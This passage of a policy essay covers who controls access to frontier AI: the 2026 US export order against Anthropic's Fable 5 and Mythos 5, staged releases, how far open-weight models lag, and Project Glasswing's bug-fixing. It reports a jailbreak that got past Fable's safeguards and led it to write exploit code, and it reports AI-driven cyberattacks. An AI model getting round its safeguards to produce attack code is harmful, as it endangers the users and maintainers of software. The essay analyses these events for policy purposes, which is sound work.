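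Ordinary commercial secrecy also makes a missing paper less revealing. If a leading company publishes nothing about a new training method, a competitor can't tell whether the company has found something dangerous, something profitable or nothing. But if an open project has published every change for years and then stops posting about one subject, its readers will notice, as Flerov did, and they can use AI to search the record for other gaps. They may also be able to test the finished model, see that it has a new ability and conclude that the missing work succeeded.

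A bigger difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that an AI model can be copied. A rival who read Turner's paper would have learned how to make plutonium but would still have had to build the reactors. Likewise, the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after Fuchs described the bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. A leaked algorithmic idea is more like Turner's paper, because a rival would still have to train a model that uses it.

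But private companies already own the chips needed to turn such an idea into a model. In 1940 nobody had a plutonium factory, and only governments could afford to build one, so the physicists were hiding their results from a few states that would need years to use them. Today several companies could test a leaked idea within days in their own data centres. Lack of computing power would still hold back everyone else, which gives AI developers some protection that the flu researchers lacked, since many virology laboratories could have repeated their work.

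Private money also weakens the government's influence over what researchers publish. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that two proposed cryptography projects would probably produce results too dangerous to publish, and suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, ask the NSA about funding instead. The foundation funded both projects, but it required Adleman to let it review any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a change. A company that spends billions of dollars of its own money on computing every few months doesn't need a grant, so a government that wants it to withhold results has to persuade it or pass a law.

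## Who decides who is let in?

In June 2026, the US government used existing export rules to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Until then, Anthropic had decided who could use them. An open project could leave such decisions to its contributors, or several governments could make them together. Whoever decides needs criteria for letting people in, and the people they reject will want some way to appeal.

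### A company and its customers

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. As with the current versions, anyone could use Fable, while Mythos went to a few organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyber defence.

Anthropic also decides what to allow each time a customer asks Fable for something. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A security engineer with an account and a legitimate task can therefore still be refused.

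Anthropic knows its models better than any outsider, and it can watch how people use them and close an account at once. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this makes AI companies "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology. They have to judge their users' intentions while competing for customers, and their commercial interests may not match the public's. A company could turn away a competitor or a critic and cite security. The applicant could ask the company to reconsider, but would generally have no outside body to appeal to.

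### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in time, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

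Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

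Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor, already known and easy for other public models to find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

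Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order denied foreign attackers very little, at least for this jailbreak, because they could download Kimi and use it instead.

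Officials still had to act before anyone had settled the technical argument. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for stopping access first and judging the merits later. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, even a few days' delay could have been harmful. But stopping access was also very disruptive, since Anthropic had, by its own account, deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

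On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often.

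The US lifted the controls with conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

It is hard to tell how far politics influenced the order. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request the same month, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure.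 Clear standards would have made it easier to tell whether security or a grudge motivated the order, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write them.

### When showing someone code counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations. It can send a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular export, effective immediately and without public consultation. Lawyers had expected the June order to take this form, and the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, confirmed that they were right.

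Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a visiting French colleague has legally exported it to France. Describing the technology in conversation can also count as an export. The rule doesn't apply to sharing with US permanent residents, who don't count as foreign persons under the regulations.

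It is much less clear that using a model over the internet is an export. The main objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that users receive Fable's answers but never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release of it. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. But people can also reverse-engineer object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations explicitly exclude it from deemed exports.

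Commerce's letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. Commerce did not concede this. In its letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it wrote that Anthropic no longer needs a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export".

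Model weights fit the export rules more easily, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign colleague would probably be a deemed export if the government controlled them.

### Would a closed core have to check nationality?

An ordinary open-source project can mostly ignore all this. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* sets out an exclusion for technology and software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction, including by downloading it from a public website. The exclusion doesn't cover some encryption software or files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun. Otherwise, a project that publishes its code can show it to anybody without asking where they are from.

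Restricting access to code can bring it under US export rules. A note to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules on research says that once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, the results become subject to the regulations if they are otherwise within the regulations' scope. That scope includes everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. A project run from California could therefore publish one version of its training code without any export obligations, but the next version could be subject to the rules if the project moved it into a closed core.

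Even a temporary restriction could have this effect. Research that its authors intend to publish is exempt, and it stays exempt during certain kinds of review, such as a review to protect patent rights. It doesn't stay exempt during a project's own review for dangerous content. A component that the project held back for three months might therefore be subject to the rules until it was published.

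A project that is "subject to" the regulations needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one, for example because of what the item is, where it is going or who will use it. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A provision on model weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026, although Reddie says BIS isn't enforcing the licensing requirement.

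Closing the core gives the government a way to control it, but doesn't by itself oblige the project to check nationalities. The June order shows how quickly that can change. Under a similar order, a project that didn't know its core members' nationalities would have to lock everyone out, as Anthropic did with its customers, instead of letting the Americans keep working. A global project with American servers would be wise to record nationalities before it had to, though some contributors would probably leave rather than disclose theirs.

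Volunteers who worked only on the public code would not need such checks. But an integrator, who has access to both parts, could break the rules by explaining to a volunteer abroad why a change had failed in the core. If the error log contained controlled technology, sending it would be an export. Returning only a score would reduce both the legal and the security risk. The integrators themselves would be more exposed to the rules. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

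### The Russian maintainers

A project that publishes everything is still subject to national law. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, posted a change that removed about a dozen people from the kernel's list of maintainers. All of them appeared to be Russian, according to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024), and the only reason he gave was "various compliance requirements". Torvalds defended the removals.

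On 24 October, another maintainer, Bottomley (2024), gave the legal reason in *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*, a reply to a farewell message from Serge Semin, one of the people removed. Bottomley apologised and summarised the lawyers' advice. Developers couldn't be on the list if their employer was under US Treasury sanctions, or if a sanctioned company owned or controlled it. He explained that Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States, and "we can't ignore the requirements of US law".

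The criterion was therefore who someone worked for, rather than their nationality. It came from sanctions law, so the export rules' exclusion for published code made no difference. Semin and the others could still read, copy and change Linux like anyone else, but they no longer had an official role in deciding what went into it. Bottomley hoped their removal would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project wouldn't also have to remove patches they had already written.

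Those affected could in effect appeal to lawyers at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project. A message on the Linux kernel mailing list explained that they could return if they showed the lawyers that they didn't work for a sanctioned organisation. One of them, Abylay Ospan, was reinstated within three weeks.

The limits of the rule were less clear. When asked about Huawei, a Chinese company under a different kind of US sanction, James Bottomley (2024) answered that the lawyers were still discussing the details. He said that until he heard otherwise, he would treat only companies on the main sanctions list as a problem.

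Linux developers argue about nearly everything in public, but they made this decision on private legal advice. In *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*, a reader's comment posted that December, geert (2024) wrote that organisers had apparently explained the reasons at an invitation-only meeting three months earlier, and that he was still waiting for a public statement and a written process. The Linux Foundation published its guidance on US sanctions, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), in late January.

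### Could contributors elect the gatekeepers?

Open projects usually give people authority because others have seen their work. In Linux, maintainers have authority because Torvalds relies on them, and nobody votes. Other projects hold elections. The roughly 1,000 developers of Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, elect a leader every year and can overturn the leader's decisions by a general vote. To join, applicants need an existing developer to vouch for them and others to confirm their identity.

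The core developers of the Python programming language elect a five-member steering council. No more than two members may work for the same employer, which helps stop one company from taking over. A new core developer needs the support of two-thirds of those who vote, and a similar majority can dismiss the whole council.

An AGI project could let such a council choose who entered its closed core. Debian does something similar on a small scale. Its security team learns of embargoed flaws that most of its developers don't know about, but those developers usually find out what the team was hiding within a couple of weeks and can judge whether it acted sensibly. Contributors to an AGI project might never see what was in the core, and would then have to decide whether to re-elect a council without knowing if the people it had rejected were dangerous or merely difficult.

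The council could help by publishing its criteria, the number of people it accepted and rejected, and as much of its reasoning as it safely could. Contributors could elect a separate panel, with access to the core, to hear appeals. The voluntary cryptography reviews of the 1980s had an appeals committee, but government officials chose its members, which did little to reassure researchers who distrusted the government.

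If a project held elections, spies could also vote in them, using accounts like those that helped Jia Tan become a maintainer of xz Utils. AI would make it easy to give each account a plausible record of contributions. The project could restrict the vote to people who had several years' service and had met other members in person, but this would exclude many honest newcomers and favour those who could afford to travel.

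Contributors might also vote to publish the core. Yudkowsky wanted an adequate project's technical leaders to be ready to erase the disks rather than let the board publish the core. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make publication less likely, but a minority could then keep the core closed against the wishes of most contributors. How much control contributors should have depends largely on how bad a leak would be. If a leak might kill millions of people, people outside the project, who would not have elected the council, also have a stake in the vote.

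### Sharing the decision among countries

National controls work best on companies that want to stay in the country. The United States could make Anthropic switch off Fable everywhere, but it had no such power over Kimi K2.7, whose weights people around the world had already downloaded.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative. These measures could change which models Americans use, but they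 wouldn't let the US government decide who else gets the Chinese ones.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that several governments develop AGI together and ban their companies from building rival frontier systems. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international body that launched early communications satellites, and presents it as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

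The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. They would include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, and refusing membership to a country willing to follow the rules. The US could block any of these decisions, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to its systems and a share of the profits.

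The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and those companies would presumably vet the people who worked on it. Volunteers would have no vote unless their governments represented them. An open community could contribute code, but it would have less say in the project than the Debian and Python communities have in theirs.

Forethought worries that involving more actors than a purely American project would make information security harder. It would try to limit this risk by encrypting the weights and giving each of the nine founding countries only a part, so that decrypting them would require the consent of six. Suppose each country independently had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing what it held to a spy. If all nine had full copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. If a thief needed six of the nine parts, the yearly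 chance of a successful theft would be about one in 200 million.

That protection covers the weights only in storage. The project would have data centres in several countries, half of them in the United States, and these centres would normally need usable weights to run the model. The engineers and officials involved would also learn training methods, and encryption cannot protect what people know. Forethought's concern is therefore more serious for ideas than for stored weights, and each new country would bring more people who knew the methods.

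In return, the founders would get checks on each other. Leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres, partly in case the United States tried to take over the project. But spies or political rivals could pressure any of the nine governments into stopping the project.

The plan also depends on spotting rival projects. Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Kaplan's figures imply that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that, so the threshold would have missed them. Forethought expects the project to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, but members might find it hard to agree on changes quickly.

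### Do gatekeepers gain too much power?

| Who decides | Criteria | Appeal | Who can hold them to account | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its own judgement of the user and the use | Usually to the company itself | Owners, customers, courts and regulators | Minutes to close an account |
| State, as in June 2026 | Nationality, then a list of trusted partners | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Courts, legislators and voters | Hours to cut people off, 18 days to restore everyone |
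| Contributors | Record of work and colleagues' trust | A panel or a general vote | The contributors who can vote | Probably weeks |
| International body | A country's membership and conduct | Another vote by members | Member governments | Slow for major decisions |

All four would gain power from controlling access to a powerful AI. They could favour friends, punish critics or keep the best systems for themselves, and secrecy would make this hard to prove. Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of self-appointed elites applies to each of them, including an elected council whose voters can't see what it is guarding. After the June order, some European legislators called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI.

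Supporters of unrestricted release reply that it leaves nobody with this power. Once the weights are public, no official can cut off a foreign researcher and no company can refuse a competitor. This argument is strong when the weights add little danger, because a gatekeeper could then do more harm than the model.

But whoever holds the weights still decides whether to publish them, and decides for everyone, including people who never had a say and might die in an attack. A gatekeeper can also correct a mistake, as Commerce did after 18 days, while a developer can't undo the release of a dangerous model.

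For models that could help kill large numbers of people, I think that difference outweighs the risk of abuse, provided somebody limits the gatekeeper's power.

Emergency orders could expire automatically unless the government publishes its evidence or convinces a judge in private. Officials could still act within hours and settle the technical merits later. Under the fourteen-day limit that Linux distributors use for embargoes, the June order would have expired on the 26th, the day Commerce began to relax it.

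## How long do staged release and restricted access delay misuse?

A gatekeeper can keep people away from a dangerous ability only while they can't get it somewhere else. Suppose a developer finishes a model that is good at breaking into computers and lets only a few organisations use it. The restriction lasts until the first of three things happens: somebody leaks the model, another developer releases one that is just as capable, or the original developer opens its own model to the public. If these would take *L*, *R* and *G* months, the delay is

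*D* = min(*L*, *R*, *G*).

The developer chooses *G* and can lengthen *L* with better security, but it has little influence over *R*.

Developers also have to guess at *L* and *R*. Suppose a developer plans to wait at least six months, and estimates an 80 per cent chance that nothing leaks in that time and a 70 per cent chance that no rival releases an equal system. If the two are independent, the chance of a full six-month delay is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent.

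The delay can differ between attackers. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it to itself, criminals still have to wait. A public release with good safeguards gives the dangerous ability only to people who can get past them.

### The cost of catching up

An imitator with less money than the developer may have to wait for the model to get cheaper. Let *C* be the cost of training an equal model today, *B* the most the imitator can spend, and *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. The imitator can afford the model once that has fallen to *B*, which takes

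*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train, an imitator with $1 million must wait ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years. Costs may fall more slowly. Seger and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 show its cost falling about tenfold between mid-2020 and September 2022, or roughly 2.7-fold a year.

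| Cost of the model, as a multiple of the imitator's budget | Wait if costs fall 2.7-fold a year | Wait if costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 7.0 years | 3.9 years |

These waits are long enough to be useful, but they apply to an imitator who knows how to build the model and lacks only money. Several companies can already spend *C*, and for them the formula gives a delay of zero. Their real delay is the time they need to find the right methods, train the model and test it.

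### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

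By then two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, using OpenAI's description of its method and about $50,000 of cloud computing. Their release on 22 August cut the delay to about six months, roughly the time it took someone to try it and succeed. Money was never the obstacle, so the formula would have given a delay of zero.

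OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may mean the staged release was unnecessary, since the copy had been public for over two months and had apparently done little harm.

Restricted access to Meta's LLaMA lasted a week. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and let researchers whose applications it approved download the weights. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, long before a small group could have afforded to train an equivalent model.

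### Shortcuts

An imitator can save money by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's did, though it had less knowledge. Restricting access to the stronger model makes distillation harder, because a rival has to use the model to collect its answers.

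An open-weight release is a bigger shortcut, because everyone else then pays only to run the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. The relevant *B* for replication is therefore the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, not the attacker's.

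*GLM-5.3* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, isn't the major factor in the speed of Chinese developers, though people often cite it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more training after the text-prediction stage, with more practice tasks and more computing power. Copying answers doesn't supply those tasks or the systems for running them at scale. If this is right, American companies would keep only part of their lead even if they prevented all copying of their models' answers.

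### The measured lag of open-weight models

The latest figure for hacking ability is from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For abilities in general, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

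In July AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from February, but on the networks it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

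Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Public tests can overestimate open models, because developers can train for a test they have seen. Interconnects says many developers buy data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones.

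Even the longest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are now short. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

All these figures leave out the time a model is kept secret before release. Interconnects suggests that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. An American model may therefore have existed for some time before the measurement begins, and the real technical lead is longer than the measured one. But a model sitting unused in a laboratory doesn't protect a hospital or a software maintainer. Restricted access can let defenders use some of that extra time to prepare, if the right people are let in.

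### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the model had no special training in hacking. Its skill came from general improvements that every other leading company was also pursuing, so *R* was unlikely to be long. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would take "something like six months" to catch up in finding bugs.

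Anthropic had evidence of a sudden jump in its models' ability to exploit software flaws. The older Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the company repeated the experiment, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified in this case.

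The first results came on 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Checking the reports, warning the software's maintainers, writing repairs and getting users to install them now took longer than finding the flaws.

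On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Many of them supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, or made software that those suppliers depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards.

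Researchers got past those safeguards within days, which led to the export order and the 18-day withdrawal. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* still accepts that the careful roll-out was justified.

How long the restriction lasted depends on which event one counts.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | What became available | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview, to a few intruders | Anthropic later cut them off |
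| April | Under 24 | A similar jump in hacking ability, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | OpenAI controlled access |
| 9 June | 63 | Fable 5, to the public | Safeguards and monitoring |
| 25 August | 140 | The weights of GLM-5.3, to everyone | None that users couldn't remove |

The last row matters most for a criminal who wants a model that nobody can monitor or switch off, although GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos Preview.

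Z.ai also used a staged release. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said that selected security partners would test it first, other customers would follow, and the weights would be published after its safety checks. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the weights came out on 25 August, three days before the company's deadline. The staged release therefore delayed public access to the weights by 11 days. That might be enough time for a partner to find an urgent problem, but it is hardly enough to fix many problems.

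### Checking Anthropic's forecast

In its June post, Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos and could release them without safeguards. That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it had only just begun by early December.

One rival already had a model with similar hacking ability when Anthropic made the prediction. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both tested in April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. A well-funded closed competitor was thus only weeks behind, if at all. Anthropic's "many" is harder to confirm, and the more worrying part of the forecast is about models without safeguards.

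The evidence on open-weight models is mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) puts GLM-5.3 close to the American models, and Interconnects reports that it beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks. But Epoch puts its lag at six to seven months. If Epoch counted from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 was only as good as the closed models of January or February, before Mythos appeared. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would speed up attacks. It also says that early tests of other open-weight models, including a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, suggest that the threat may be smaller than feared.

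In October Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a task like the one that had impressed people in Anthropic's April experiment. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before most users receive the update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 per release. The two experiments were different, so their scores aren't comparable, but anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 could now attempt work that had recently been a reason to withhold a model.

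If open-weight models had trailed Mythos Preview by the usual six to seven months, one would have matched it between early October and early November. AISI warned against assuming the usual lag, because open models might take longer to match an unusually big jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December, had a general-ability score that a closed model had reached three months earlier. It is therefore a plausible match for the closed models of April, but general ability is an imperfect guide to hacking ability.

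Anthropic's forecast therefore looks about right so far, and Stamos's looks close. Anthropic and Stamos both predicted a delay of months rather than years, and neither assumed that anyone would have to steal the model.

A model that matches Mythos Preview no longer matches the best models. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Each jump like this starts a new delay, and defenders may still be fixing the flaws that the last jump exposed.

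### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used agent software that security professionals had written to test their own defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on commercial models through illegally resold access. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

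The programs searched more thoroughly than people do, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run. But they attacked familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or key, and made enough noise that defenders could easily detect them. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but that timing doesn't show that the delay had worked until then. The NCSC didn't say which models the attackers had used, and older models can find a forgotten key. AI-assisted attacks had also started earlier, since Axios reported one on Taiwan's government in August. Resold access doesn't involve open weights. It lets unauthorized people run a closed model, and the company can end it if it identifies the account.

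The attacks don't show that the delay was useless, because nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April without safeguards. Project Glasswing was also mainly a search for unnoticed flaws in widely used software, and it couldn't make a company change an old password. If criminals mostly attacked through old passwords and exposed systems, the number of attacks is weak evidence of whether the programme's repairs did any good.

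Even official statements about attacks changed within weeks. In September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), record numbers of repairs had not yet brought a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still said much the same on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced the rise. The earlier statements may have concerned attacks on newly discovered flaws, while the later one covered any attack that used AI. Investigators also need time to find out how a break-in happened.

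Researchers could get better evidence by checking how often attackers try to exploit the flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired, and whether they succeed against organisations that hadn't installed the repairs. They could also compare early partners with similar organisations that joined later. If attackers often tried to exploit repaired flaws and failed, the extra months would have prevented harm.

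### What defenders did with the time

Big companies fixed many flaws. Anthropic reported in its May update that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Businesses also fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. So part of the improvement came from models that anyone could use, not from the restriction on Mythos.

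Open-source projects moved more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them, and by 22 May it had these results for flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a similar picture for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported and only 97 fixed.

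Anthropic expected about 3,900 of its findings to prove real and serious. If all 75 repairs had come in the 45 days since the announcement, repairing 3,900 at that rate would have taken over six years. That estimate is too long, because many maintainers had only just received their reports and Anthropic probably missed some repairs that nobody announced. The pace later increased. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 3 November the Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

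By a rough estimate, there was little time to spare. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and the software industry usually allows users about 45 days to install a repair before publishing the details, so users needed 59 days from the report to be safe. If the delay ended with GLM-5.3 on day 140, a typical flaw had to be reported to its maintainer by 27 June. If the maintainer needed the full 90 days that the industry normally allows for a repair, the deadline was 12 April, five days after the announcement. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had about 25 days to find typical flaws, assuming they got access immediately.

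Many users take longer than 45 days to install an update, and some never do. Epoch's Firefox experiment suggests that these users are in more danger than they used to be, because attackers can learn from a published patch what to exploit. Releasing many patches in a short time helps people who update quickly but may briefly harm those who don't. Anthropic told software makers to release patches more often, and users to spend less time testing patches before installing them.

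Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit from AI more than defenders, at least in the short term. Attackers can let an AI agent try things and fail, but a hospital can't risk that on systems patients depend on, and Chismon thought automated defences weren't yet mature enough to rely on. A longer delay helps only if defenders can use the extra time, and money for staff and testing might help some of them more than another month would.

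### Did open-source maintainers get in early enough?

A few open-source maintainers got access to Mythos. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that work on open-source security. But most maintainers got bug reports from Mythos without access to the model.

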